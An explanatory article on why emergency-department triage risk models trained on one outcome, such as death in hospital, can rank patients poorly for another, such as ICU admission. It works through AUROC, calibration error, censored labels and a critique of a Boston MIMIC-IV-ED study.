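# Why hospital triage models that predict one outcome well can fail on another

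## Triage, prediction targets and how a risk score is judged

Triage is the quick sorting of patients who arrive at an emergency department, so that staff treat those in most danger first. A triage model is a statistical aid to this sorting. It uses what a nurse records in the first minutes of a visit to estimate the risk of a later event, such as death in hospital or transfer to an intensive care unit (ICU). Hospitals record many such events, and a model's developers must choose one to train it on. A model that ranks patients well by their risk of one event can rank them hardly better than chance by their risk of another. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (Sadhuka, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported such a failure in records from a Boston emergency department.

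### From the triage desk to home, a ward or intensive care

Suppose a 68-year-old woman arrives by ambulance, short of breath. A triage nurse takes her temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation, asks her to rate her pain from 0 to 10, and briefly notes why she came (the "chief complaint"). The nurse then assigns her a level of urgency. In the United States, 94% of emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) for this, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). The ESI goes back to 1998 work by the emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, and has five levels, from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent).

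The nurse works through four questions in a fixed order. The first is whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing or a shock to the heart. Patients who do are level 1. The second is whether the situation is high-risk, or the patient is confused or in severe pain or distress. Any of these makes the patient level 2. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resources the visit will take. Patients who need none are level 5, those who need one are level 4, and those who need two or more are level 3. All laboratory tests together count as one resource, so blood tests plus a chest X-ray make two, while tablets and crutches don't count. The last question is about vital signs. If an adult has a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92%, the nurse must reconsider the level. Suppose the woman doesn't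 qualify for level 1 or 2 on the first two questions and needs blood tests and an X-ray. She would be level 3, but her heart rate is 112 and her saturation is 91%, so the nurse moves her up to level 2.

Levels 1 and 2 thus indicate danger, and levels 3 to 5 indicate how much care a stable patient is likely to need. None of the levels is a forecast of where the patient will go after the emergency department. The Emergency Nurses Association notes that a patient with very low blood sugar or a severe allergic reaction can be at level 1 on arrival and still go home from the emergency department. *Benchmarking emergency department prediction models with machine learning* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) covers 441,437 adult visits to one hospital, of which 54% were at level 3 and about 6% at level 1. Of the 25,363 visits at level 1, 5,349 (21%) did not lead to a hospital admission.

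Those visits come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a public database used in much of the research on triage models. It covers about 425,000 stays in the emergency department of the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2019 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV-ED*). Researchers get access after completing a training course and signing a data use agreement. To protect patients, the curators replaced all identifiers and moved every date into the years 2100 to 2200. One table tracks each stay from arrival to departure. Five more hold the triage measurements, later vital signs, medicines the patient was already taking, medicines dispensed in the department, and diagnoses. Because the data come from routine care, they have gaps. MIMIC's *The triage table* lists 23,415 stays without a temperature and 6,987 without an ESI level, and even major events such as the insertion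 of a breathing tube often lack clear documentation.

After some hours a clinician decides where the woman goes next. If she goes home, her record ends with the time she left, the entry "home" and up to nine diagnosis codes, which trained coders add later for billing. If she goes to a ward, her stay receives a hospital identifier that links it to MIMIC-IV, the same hospital's wider database, which contains her prescriptions, her procedures and whether she left the hospital alive. If she goes to intensive care, either directly or from the ward, a separate system adds fluids, infusions and frequent bedside observations.

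Sadhuka and colleagues describe such a sequence as a funnel in which fewer patients continue at each stage, and those who do leave more information behind. Of 425,087 visits, they count 182,803 that led to an ordinary ward and 20,213 that led straight to intensive care. Another 8,368 patients moved from a ward to intensive care later. About half of all visits ended without a hospital stay, and about one in fifteen reached an ICU. The number of admissions depends on how "admitted" is defined, so it needs a definition before anyone can train a model to predict it. In MIMIC's *edstays* table, the field for how patients left the department lists 158,010 of the same visits as "admitted", 241,632 as "home", and 377 as deaths in the department.

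A woman who went home from the emergency department has no outcome for death in hospital, because she had no hospital stay in which she could have died or survived. There are also no results for tests that nobody ordered, and no record can show whether a night in intensive care would have helped her. If she returns to the same department two days later, the database includes that visit, but it does not include visits to a different hospital. Her death may well be recorded, however, because the wider database draws on state death records for up to one year after a patient leaves the hospital or the emergency department (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). A researcher could use these records to study deaths after discharge home, but that is a different outcome from death in hospital, measured over a different period and under different care.

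### Training a model on a target

A model's target is the outcome it is trained to predict. Each past visit in the training data has a set of features, which are the triage measurements and the chief complaint in numerical form, and a label, which is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. Logistic regression, the simplest common method, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum z into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Training searches for the weights that make the labels in the data most probable, and those labels are the only definition of illness it uses.

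Once the weights are fixed, the model can score any new patient. Its builders check the scores on visits they kept out of training. Xie and colleagues, for instance, set aside a random 20% of their visits (88,287) and trained on the other 353,150. They did this for three targets: admission to hospital (47% of visits), a "critical outcome" that combines death in hospital with transfer to an ICU within 12 hours (6%), and a return to the emergency department within 72 hours (3%). The visits are the same for each target, but the labels differ, so the weights and scores differ too.

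### Discrimination and AUROC

Discrimination is how well a score separates the patients who have the outcome from those who do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, AUROC for short. The curve plots the share of true cases that a test catches against its share of false alarms, at every possible cut-off. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, showed that the area has a plain meaning, which does not require the curve at all. Pick at random one patient with the outcome and one without. The AUROC is the probability that the one with the outcome has the higher score. To calculate it, compare every patient with the outcome to every patient without it, count 1 for a pair in the right order, ½ for a tie and 0 for a pair in the wrong order, and take the average. As a formula, which *Discrimination,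 Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) also gives:

AUROC = P(score with outcome > score without) + ½ P(the two scores are equal)

Here are six invented patients, all of them admitted, with their scores from a model whose target is death in hospital.

| Patient | Score | Died in hospital | Went to intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | yes | yes |
| B | 0.30 | no | no |
| C | 0.10 | yes | no |
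| D | 0.10 | no | no |
| E | 0.05 | no | no |
| F | 0.02 | no | yes |

Two patients died and four survived, which makes eight pairs. Patient A scores higher than all four survivors, which gives 4 points. Patient C scores lower than B (0 points), ties with D (½) and scores higher than E and F (2), for a total of 2½. The AUROC is 6½ / 8, or 0.81.

An AUROC of 1 would mean that every patient who died scored higher than every survivor, and random scores would give 0.5 on average. Below 0.5, patients with the outcome tend to have lower scores than patients without it. Reversing the order of the six patients, for example, changes the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.19, which is 1 minus 0.81. The scores of a model with an AUROC of 0.19 therefore reflect a real pattern, unlike those of a model at 0.5, but treating the highest-scoring patients first would be worse than choosing at random.

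AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* with a model for ovarian cancer. Dividing all its predicted risks by 100 would make a woman who almost certainly has cancer seem not to need major surgery, but it would not change the AUROC. They add that no AUROC is high enough by itself to make a model useful, because the measure ignores the consequences of missed cases and false alarms.

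### Calibration and its average error

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. If a score is well calibrated, about one in ten patients with a score of 0.10 has the outcome. Calibration is separate from discrimination. A model that gave every patient the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5, because every pair of patients would have tied scores.

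The expected calibration error (ECE) puts the disagreement into one number. In the definition that *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) uses, it is the average distance between a patient's score and the true rate of the outcome among all patients with that score. Since few patients share exactly the same score, researchers estimate it in groups. They sort patients into groups with similar scores, take the gap between the average score and the observed rate in each, and average the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

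ECE ≈ sum over groups of (patients in group / all patients) × |observed rate − average score|

Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients have scores around 0.02 and 8 of them die, a rate of 0.01. The other 200 have scores around 0.20 and 60 die, a rate of 0.30. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each group's gap between score and death rate by its share of patients, which gives 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.028.

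The grouping can hide errors. If half of those 200 patients had scores of 0.10 and half had 0.30, while the true rate was 0.20 in both halves, the group would show no gap, although every score was wrong by 0.10. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) also notes that the estimated ECE falls as the number of patients grows, even if the model's calibration stays the same. Van Calster and colleagues prefer a plot of observed against predicted risk, which shows at which levels of risk a model's predictions are too high or too low.

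### What can differ between training and use

A test is in-distribution when it uses the same target and the same kind of patients as training. The random 20% of visits that Xie and colleagues held back is an in-distribution test set. A test is out-of-distribution when the patients, the target or the relation between them differs from training. Medical statisticians use a similar pair of terms, internal and external validation, but Van Calster and colleagues define external validation as testing in a new place, period or setting. A model can therefore pass external validation without being tested on any outcome other than the one it was trained to predict.

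Patients can differ between hospitals. A hospital in a retirement town sees more 80-year-olds than one beside a university. If an 80-year-old with given vital signs has the same risk at both hospitals, the difference is a covariate shift. The distribution of patient features, p(x), changes, while the probability of the outcome given those features, p(y | x), stays the same.

Target change means scoring a model on an outcome other than the one it was trained on, and it can happen even when the patients stay the same. In the table of six patients, the scores have an AUROC of 0.81 for death but exactly 0.5 for intensive care, because A ranks above all four patients who did not go there and F ranks below all four. Real outcomes also overlap only partly. Xie and colleagues count 24,607 visits with a transfer to an ICU within 12 hours, 4,091 with a death in hospital and 26,174 with at least one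 of the two, which leaves 2,524 with both. Nine in ten of the early transfers did not end in death, and more than a third of the deaths followed no early transfer.

Changing the target outcome harms calibration more predictably than it harms discrimination. *Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage* (Solaiman, Sebastian and Tobden, 2026) uses a cohort of 10,000 patients from the Boston data, of whom 1,211 died in hospital and 4,514 went to an ICU within 24 hours. A score whose average matches the death rate is therefore about 0.33 too low, on average, as a risk of intensive care. Its expected calibration error (ECE) for intensive care is at least this large, even if it ranks the patients perfectly.

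Finally, the recorded outcomes can differ from the outcomes that matter. Labels are selective when an earlier decision, such as whether to admit a patient or order a test, determines whose outcome is recorded. Suppose clinicians had sent patients D and E home. Their entries under "died in hospital" would be blank, four pairs would remain instead of eight, and the AUROC for death would be 0.75 instead of 0.81, even though no score had changed. If clinicians decide from the recorded features alone, selective labels can amount to a covariate shift. But clinicians often also use information missing from the data, such as slurred speech, an example from Sadhuka and colleagues. Then admitted patients differ in risk from patients with the same recorded features who went home, so p(y | x) among the admitted differs from p(y | x) among all who came in.

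Outcomes missing for this reason are often called "censored", a word with an older meaning in survival analysis. There, a time of death is censored when observation stops before the patient dies, so the researcher knows only the minimum time the patient lived. In MIMIC's documentation, deaths more than a year after discharge are censored in this sense. In the sense that matters for triage models, which Sadhuka and colleagues also use, an outcome is censored when it is missing because the patient went home or had no test. The entry is blank and gives no minimum survival time.

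## The emergency department experiment

Sadhuka and three colleagues first posted their study on 12 November 2025, and it later appeared in the proceedings of a symposium on machine learning for health. The study is mainly about a "funnel model", a statistical model for settings in which a series of decisions determines whose outcome is recorded. The model estimates patients' risks and clinicians' admission thresholds together. As a case study, the researchers used it to estimate how high a patient's risk of death must be before clinicians at the Boston hospital admit them. The estimated threshold was slightly higher for women, at 5.1% for intensive care compared with 4.5% for men. The researchers also compared the funnel model's predictions with those of simpler models, including a random forest that did little better than chance.

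### The visits, the features and the two tasks

The experiment used the 425,087 visits in MIMIC's table of emergency stays, 229,898 by women and 195,189 by men. Sadhuka and colleagues fitted their model separately to women and men and report each result for both groups.

The researchers took seven measurements from the triage record: the vital signs, with systolic and diastolic blood pressure counted separately, and the pain score. The model also uses the square of each measurement, because a very slow heartbeat and a very fast one can both be dangerous. Ten yes-or-no features represent common complaints, such as chest pain or dizziness, and age brings the total to 25 features. The researchers replaced missing or impossible values with the average. They left out the nurse's ESI level so they could later compare it with the model's risk estimates.

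This is a limited description of a patient. The benchmark by Xie and colleagues uses the same ten complaints, which together cover at most 39% of its visits. Sadhuka and colleagues' model also doesn't use age at triage, where it would help, because they treat age as something the hospital learns on admission. MIMIC has an age for every patient, and age was the most important feature for predicting both admission and the critical outcome in the random forests that Xie and colleagues trained.

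The models were tested on predicting death and admission to intensive care. Death was predicted only for patients whose outcome was known, those admitted to a ward or an ICU (about 203,000 visits). ICU admission was known for every visit and happened in about 28,600 of them. The two outcomes are closely related. Among ICU patients, 13.1% of women and 12.4% of men died, compared with 0.5% and 0.6% of those treated only on wards. At these rates, roughly four in five recorded deaths were among ICU patients. But about seven in eight ICU patients survived, so most positive cases in the ICU task were negative cases in the death task.

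### Results for women and men

Sadhuka and colleagues compared their funnel model with four others. Three were logistic regressions that differed in their labels. The first was trained to predict death, using only patients whose outcome was recorded. The second was trained to predict ICU admission, using all visits. The third also used all visits, and filled in the missing labels by counting everyone who went home as a survivor. The fourth model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and it was also trained to predict death.

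The figures below are averages over the two tasks, so the forest's AUROC of 0.535 is the mean of its AUROCs for death and ICU admission.

| Model and training labels | AUROC, women | AUROC, men | ECE, women | ECE, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, recorded deaths | 0.535 | 0.527 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Logistic regression, recorded deaths | 0.658 | 0.643 | 0.145 | 0.108 |
| Logistic regression, ICU admission | 0.674 | 0.669 | 0.276 | 0.331 |
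| Logistic regression, filled-in deaths | 0.633 | 0.600 | 0.472 | 0.461 |
| Funnel model | 0.677 | 0.678 | 0.011 | 0.014 |

The forest scores barely above 0.5 for either sex. The funnel model scores highest, but it ranks patients hardly better than a logistic regression trained on ICU admission. Its lead is 0.009 for men and 0.003 for women, and the lead for women could be due to chance, since only about 2,200 deaths were recorded among them.

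Its lead in calibration looks much larger, but the errors of the simpler models are suspiciously high. In the logistic regression with filled-in deaths, everyone who went home counts as a survivor, so the death rate in the training data is about 1%. Ordinary fitting makes the average score equal to that rate. Scores that average 1% cannot be wrong by 0.47 on average when about 2% of admitted women died and 6% of all women went to intensive care. The scores must have averaged nearly one half. A common option in machine learning software has this effect because it gives rare outcomes extra weight in training, so that the few deaths count as much as the many survivals. Sadhuka and colleagues do not mention using it. If they did, much of the gap in calibration comes from that option, and rescaling the scores would close part of it. The AUROCs would hardly change, since they depend only on the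 order of the scores.

The change of target cannot fully explain the forest's low average, although Sadhuka and colleagues attribute it to the tasks the forest was not trained for. The logistic regression was also trained on recorded deaths and tested on the same two tasks, but it averaged 0.658 for women and 0.643 for men, about 0.12 more than the forest. Something about the forest, or about how the researchers fitted it, must account for most of the difference. They do not report how many trees it had or how deep the trees were, and both can affect how well a forest ranks patients when few of them die.

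The same comparison does not prove that changing the target was harmless. Sadhuka and colleagues note that models trained only on death tend to rank deaths better and ICU admissions worse. If a model gains 0.05 on one task and loses 0.05 on the other, its average stays the same. The averages for the two logistic regressions trained on recorded deaths and on ICU admission differ by only 0.016 for women and 0.026 for men, but their results on each task could differ much more.

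### What the average implies about each task

The explanation that Sadhuka and colleagues give for the forest is that it performs well on its training target but fails to generalise to the other tasks, so that the average ends up close to random. They give no AUROC for either task. Still, two numbers with a known average cannot vary freely. If the forest's average for women is 0.535, its two AUROCs must add up to 1.07:

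AUROC for ICU admission = 2 × 0.535 − AUROC for death

For men the sum is 1.054. The table shows what different results on death would imply for intensive care.

| If the forest's AUROC for death was | its AUROC for ICU admission was, for women | and for men |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
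| 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

If the forest predicted death fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.70, then its AUROC for intensive care among women was 0.37. Its ranking would have been reversed, with the woman who went to the ICU scoring lower than the woman who did not in 63% of pairs. A forest that ranked women at random for intensive care would have had an AUROC of 0.50 on that task and an average of 0.60 across the two outcomes.

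The averages therefore imply that the forest either ranked patients backwards for intensive care or was poor at both tasks. They rule out the most natural reading of the explanation, that the forest was good at one task and no better than chance at the other. If its AUROC for ICU admission was 0.50, its AUROC for death was only 0.57 for women and 0.55 for men, which few people would call good.

A strong reversal is possible in principle, but the death rates make it hard to believe. Of the women in intensive care, 13.1% died and 86.9% survived. The AUROC for ICU admission is a weighted average over these two groups:

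AUROC for ICU admission = 0.131 × D + 0.869 × S

Here D is the chance that a woman who died after a stay in intensive care has a higher score than a woman who never went there, and S is the same chance for a woman who survived intensive care. If the forest was good at predicting death, D should be well above one half. With D at 0.70, an overall AUROC of 0.37 requires S to be 0.32. Survivors of intensive care would then have had lower scores about two times in three than women who never went there, a group that includes everyone who went home from the emergency department.

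In the benchmark by Xie and colleagues, patients with a critical outcome, nearly all of whom went to an ICU, averaged 91 heartbeats and 18.9 breaths a minute, compared with 84 and 17.3 for patients discharged from the emergency department. The critical group also had lower blood pressure and less oxygen in their blood, and their average age was 65, compared with 46. A model that has learned the usual signs of approaching death should therefore give many ICU patients high scores, including those who will survive.

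Age can work in the other direction once patients are old. *The Scoring Model to Predict ICU Stay and Mortality After Emergency Admissions* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used the same Boston database to build separate point scores for intensive care and for death in 30,366 patients with atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat. In the score for death within three days, patients aged 85 or over get 11 points and those under 56 get none. In the score for intensive care, patients under 80 get 2 points and older patients get none. Very old patients are thus more likely to die but, with everything else equal, slightly less likely to go to an ICU. A forest that relied heavily on age could therefore do worse on the ICU task. But age alone seems too weak to reverse the whole ranking, because a systolic blood pressure below 90 adds 26 points to both scores, more than any other feature,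 and fast breathing and a fast heartbeat also add points to both.

The missing ages could have added to the problem. Sadhuka and colleagues do not specify whether the forest used age. If it did, they had to fill in ages for patients who went home, and their general rule was to replace missing values with the average. In the benchmark by Xie and colleagues, admitted patients were 60 years old on average. If the inserted average came from admitted patients like these, the patients who went home would have appeared about 14 years older than they were. This would have raised those patients' scores for death and lowered the AUROC for intensive care. However, the logistic regression on recorded deaths would have been affected in the same way if it used age, and its AUROC still averaged 0.658.

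Separate AUROCs for the two tasks would settle the question. Sadhuka and colleagues cite the appendix as evidence that the funnel model predicts both outcomes well, but the appendix compares predicted and actual rates of admission and death, and gives no AUROC by task for any model. The researchers have released their code for the funnel model and for preparing the data, so anyone with access to MIMIC could fit a forest to the same visits and calculate both AUROCs. That forest might not match the original, whose settings are unknown.

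### Deaths in intensive care or among all admitted patients

Sadhuka and colleagues also describe the training target in two ways. When they introduce the logistic regression on recorded deaths, they say they train it on every patient whose outcome is available, which in the Boston data means everyone admitted. But when they explain the forest's result, they give its target as "y in ICU", where y stands for death.

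About 106,000 of the women's visits led to an admission, and some 2,200 of these ended in death. Only about 13,000 led to intensive care, with some 1,700 deaths. The training data for a forest built on the ICU patients alone would have included most of the deaths but few of the survivors. The forest would have learned which very sick patients die, but not how they differ from patients who have a short, uneventful stay on a ward.

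If Sadhuka and colleagues trained the forest this way, both tasks in the table are out-of-distribution. ICU admission is a different target, and although death among all admitted patients is the same target, most of those patients are much healthier than the ones in training. The forest could then have been good at predicting which ICU patients die and close to chance on both of the averaged tasks, with AUROCs of perhaps 0.55 and 0.52, without its predictions being reversed on either.

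This reading fits the arithmetic best. It also makes sense of another phrase in the explanation, which lists the tasks the forest failed on as "censored y and ICU admission". Sadhuka and colleagues treated the outcomes of patients who went home as unknown, so they did not test the forest on those patients' deaths. But if the forest was trained only on ICU patients, "censored y" could refer to deaths on the wards, which were left out of its training data but available for testing.

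This reading would change what the experiment is evidence of. Part of the forest's failure would come from predicting the same outcome in different patients, and only part from a change of target. The good in-distribution result would be an AUROC for deaths within intensive care, which the study does not report. On any reading, the only support for the claim that the forest predicts its own target well is one sentence without a number.

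### The simulated patients

The Boston analysis treated the outcomes of patients who went home as unknown, so it could not show how well any of the models predict deaths among those patients. To test such predictions, Sadhuka and colleagues invented patients whose outcomes they knew, then hid some of the outcomes from the models.

Each simulated patient has six randomly drawn features, three known in the emergency department and three more known after admission to hospital. A logistic formula with randomly drawn weights turns them into an average risk of death. The simulated clinician sees a risk that varies around this average, as if the clinician had noticed something that is not in the record. If that risk is above a first threshold, the patient is admitted to the hospital, and if it is above a second, higher threshold, the patient goes to intensive care. The patient then dies with a probability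 equal to the latest risk. To test predictions, the researchers hid the outcome of every patient who did not reach intensive care, and the models had to predict deaths among these patients.

| Model and training labels | AUROC, censored patients | ECE, censored patients |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, recorded deaths | 0.625 | 0.347 |
| Logistic regression, recorded deaths | 0.722 | 0.302 |
| Logistic regression, ICU admission | 0.743 | 0.155 |
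| Logistic regression, filled-in deaths | 0.739 | 0.166 |
| Funnel model | 0.786 | 0.040 |

These AUROCs measure prediction of a single outcome, death, which was also the training target. The test patients, however, are at lower risk than the training patients. The forest's AUROC is again well below that of the logistic regression trained on the same labels, by 0.097. A change of target cannot explain this gap, which supports the suspicion that much of the forest's weakness in the Boston data also has another cause.

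More surprisingly, the logistic regression trained on ICU admission predicted deaths among the censored patients better than the one trained on recorded deaths. It had the wrong target, but it was trained on every patient instead of only those in intensive care. Its weights differed from the true ones by 1.33 on average, compared with 0.21 for the model trained on recorded deaths, but some errors in the weights, such as doubling every weight, do not affect the AUROC.

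Changing the target did little harm here because the simulated clinicians send patients to intensive care for only one reason, a high risk of death. ICU admission is therefore a noisy record of the same risk that the models are meant to predict. Real clinicians may also consider whether a bed is free, whether treatment would help and what the patient wants.

The simulation also favours some of the models. The funnel model should be expected to win because it has the same structure as the process that produced the data. The logistic regressions have an advantage over the forest because the average risk follows a logistic formula. The simulated patients are also far more likely to die than real ones. Since the weights and the constant are as likely to be negative as positive, the patients' average risk of death is about 50%, and the thresholds for hospital and intensive care average 25% and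 50%. In the Boston data, about 1% of visits ended in a recorded death, and the funnel model estimates the thresholds at 0.3% to 0.4% for the hospital and about 5% for intensive care. The value of 0.625 shows that a forest can do badly on censored patients under the simulation's conditions, but it does not estimate how well a forest would rank the patients whom a Boston emergency department sends home.

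### Deaths after discharge home

The study treats the outcome of every visit that ended in the emergency department as unknown. The funnel model also treats each of these visits as a sign that a clinician judged the patient's risk to be below the admission threshold. This is clearly wrong for some visits. Besides the 377 deaths in the department, MIMIC lists 7,025 visits that ended with a transfer and 6,155 in which the patient left without being seen. Sadhuka and colleagues excluded no visits, so any of these without a linked hospital stay presumably count as discharges.

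Deaths at home are missing from the analysis, although the state death records in the wider database cover many of them. According to MIMIC's *patients table*, its curators matched patients to the Massachusetts registry of vital records by name, date of birth and social security number. When Johnson and colleagues added the state records in June 2022, the number of ICU patients with a known date of death rose from 8,223 to 23,844. The matching is imperfect, so an empty date of death can mean either that the patient survived the following year or that the curators found no record of the death.

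Hong and colleagues used these dates to count deaths within 3, 7 and 30 days of the emergency visit, including deaths after discharge from the emergency department. On the 6,073 patients held back for testing, their point scores had an AUROC of 0.782 for death within three days and 0.724 for a stay in intensive care, though only 84 of these patients died within three days. The results show that triage measurements, together with age and a few other details, can rank patients reasonably well for both outcomes, at least among people with atrial fibrillation. Each score was built for its own outcome, so the results don't show how a model trained on one outcome would do on the other.

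The same dates would allow a partial test of the forest on real patients who went home. A researcher could train it on deaths in hospital and check whether it gave higher scores to the discharged patients who died within 30 days. Sadhuka and colleagues did not run this test, so all their results for patients with censored outcomes come from the simulation.

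## How a change of target changes the ranking

Sadhuka and colleagues attribute the forest's low average to tasks it was not trained on. Changing the target can have this effect. The change in AUROC depends on the covariance between the patients' ranks and their risks of the second outcome, and a short formula gives its exact size.

### The AUROC of an old score on a new outcome

A patient's rank here is the share of patients with lower scores plus half the share with the same score, including the patient. Ranks lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. In the first section's table of six invented patients, A has a rank of 0.92 and F has a rank of 0.08.

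Suppose a fraction p of all patients have the second outcome. Pick one of them at random and compare this patient with someone picked at random from everybody. With probability p the other person also has the outcome, and then either of the two is equally likely to have the higher score. With probability 1 − p the other person does not have it, and then the chance that the patient with the outcome scores higher is simply the AUROC. The average rank of the patients with the outcome is therefore

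average rank = p × ½ + (1 − p) × AUROC

and solving for the AUROC gives

AUROC = ½ + (average rank − ½) / (1 − p)

Patients A and F, the two who went to intensive care, have an average rank of 0.5. The AUROC for intensive care is therefore 0.5, which matches the result from counting pairs.

The next step replaces outcomes with risks. Let r be a patient's rank and q the patient's risk of the second outcome, given the recorded features. Patients with twice the risk supply twice as many cases, so the average rank of the cases is the average of r × q over all patients, divided by p. The covariance of r and q is the average of r × q minus the product of the two separate averages, which is p/2. It is positive if high-ranking patients tend to have high risks and negative if they tend to have low ones. Substituting it into the last equation gives

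AUROC = ½ + cov(r, q) / (p(1 − p))

Walz, Eberl and Gneiting (2025), in *Assessing Monotone Dependence*, derive the same expression from a more general measure, which also works for outcomes with many ordered values, such as length of stay. They divide the covariance between the score's ranks and the outcome's ranks by the variance of the outcome's ranks. For a yes-or-no outcome, their measure reduces to the AUROC.

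The formula holds for any score, calibrated or not. It does not include the original target, which affects the result only through how the model ranks patients. A high AUROC for death therefore does not guarantee any particular AUROC for intensive care unless the risks of the two are related.

The AUROC is 0.5 when the covariance is zero. This happens if the second risk is unrelated to the score, or if it rises along one part of the ranking and falls along another so that the two trends cancel. In the second case, the features might still predict the second outcome very well, but with a different ranking from the one the model learned. If the falls outweigh the rises, the covariance is negative and the AUROC drops below 0.5, which means the model tends to rank patients who have the second outcome below those who don't. The AUROC can also be higher for the second outcome than for the first,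 because the second risk may follow the ranking more closely.

*Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (Gneiting and Walz, 2019) reports a simulation of a bell-shaped quantity and three scores whose correlations with it were 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. A case was any draw in which the quantity was at least one standard deviation above its average. The AUROCs were 0.91, 0.72 and 0.61, so even a correlation of 0.2 kept the AUROC well above 0.5, the level of chance. If two risks rise together across the whole range of patients, the AUROC therefore falls to chance only when the risks are almost uncorrelated. Real patients differ in kind as well as in severity, so trends that cancel each other out are a more plausible cause of such a fall.

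### Four kinds of patients

A hypothetical emergency department has four equally large groups of patients. A model takes each patient's group as input and ranks the groups perfectly by their risk of death.

| Group | Rank | Risk of death | Risk of ICU admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frail, near the end of life | 0.875 | 20% | 5% |
| Severe infection | 0.625 | 15% | 60% |
| Dangerous but treatable | 0.375 | 1% | 50% |
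| Minor illness or injury | 0.125 | 0.1% | 1% |

The frail patients might have advanced cancer or dementia and have decided with their families against intensive care. The second group might have septic shock or severe pneumonia, and intensive care may save them. The third group might have taken an overdose or have a diabetic crisis, and they need hourly checks for a day or two but nearly always recover. The last group has sprained ankles or mild stomach bugs.

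For intensive care, p is the average of the four risks, 0.29. To find the covariance, multiply each group's risk by the distance of its rank from ½ and take the average:

(0.375 × 0.05 + 0.125 × 0.60 − 0.125 × 0.50 − 0.375 × 0.01) / 4 = 0.0069

Dividing the covariance by 0.29 × 0.71 gives 0.03, and adding 0.5 gives an AUROC of 0.53 for intensive care. For death, the covariance is 0.0230 and p is 0.09, so the same calculation gives an AUROC of 0.78.

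The model uses only the patient's group, and no other order of the groups would give an AUROC above 0.78 for death. Ranking the groups by ICU risk would give an AUROC of 0.84 for intensive care, so intensive care is no harder to predict than death. The AUROC for intensive care falls to 0.53 entirely because the model ranks the groups by risk of death instead. Most of the loss comes from the frail patients, who are first in one order and third in the other. The loss is smaller in the opposite direction, from 0.78 to 0.60, when the ranking by ICU risk is used to predict death.

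The ranking by risk of death would do better on an outcome concentrated in its top group. Suppose a palliative care team, which treats pain and distress in serious illness, visits 60% of the frail patients, 10% of those with severe infections, 1% of the third group and none of the last. The ranking would predict these visits with an AUROC of 0.90, although the model was not trained on them.

The mix of patients also affects how well the model ranks them. If the hospital were near several nursing homes, the frail group might make up 40% of its patients and each of the other groups 20%. If the risks within each group stayed the same, the model's AUROC for death would fall only slightly, to 0.74, but its AUROC for intensive care would drop to 0.42, which is worse than chance. A covariate shift can therefore reverse a model's ranking on another outcome while hardly affecting its performance on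 its own target.

In the example, at most a quarter of the deaths in the frail group can be among patients who went to intensive care, so at least 42% of all deaths must be among patients who never did. In the Boston data, that share was roughly one in five. Patients who are likely to die but unlikely to enter intensive care were evidently a smaller part of the Boston data, which is another reason to doubt that the change of target alone lowered the forest's score to 0.535.

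### Features that help on a proxy and hurt on the real outcome

The four groups differ in only one feature, but most models combine many, and some can move a patient's score in the right direction for one outcome and the wrong direction for another. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) worked out when it is better to leave such a feature out of a model trained on a proxy. Their main example comes from criminal justice, where courts want to know who will commit another crime but have data only on who was arrested again.

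Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Police there catch a larger share of offenders, so this person probably committed fewer crimes to get the same record. Unless the neighbourhood itself has a strong effect on crime, this person is also less likely to commit another one. But they are more likely to be arrested again, because the police are still there. A model that predicts arrests from past arrests and neighbourhood will correctly give this person the higher score for arrest, but that score ranks the two people in the wrong order for crime. A model without the neighbourhood would at least have scored them equally.

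The general result compares two predictions of the proxy, one using features x and the other using x and an additional feature z. Adding z makes the predictions vary among people with the same x, and this variation adds to the squared error unless it follows the true outcome. If the fuller prediction has a zero or negative covariance with the true outcome among people with the same x, the model without z has an equal or smaller squared error on the true outcome. When the fuller prediction is linear in z, the signs of two correlations are enough to check this. The model is better without z if, among people with the same x, z correlates positively with the proxy and negatively with the true outcome, or the reverse. A yes-or-no feature always meets the linearity condition because it has only two values.

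If a feature's effects on the proxy and on the true outcome have opposite signs, that is reason enough to drop it. A feature may also be worth dropping when the signs match, because the proxy may exaggerate its effect. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise unrelated to the features, adding features does no harm, and the usual advice to include everything is sound. Developers can estimate the sign for the proxy from their data, but they usually lack data on the true outcome, so they must judge that sign from what they know about how the proxy is produced.

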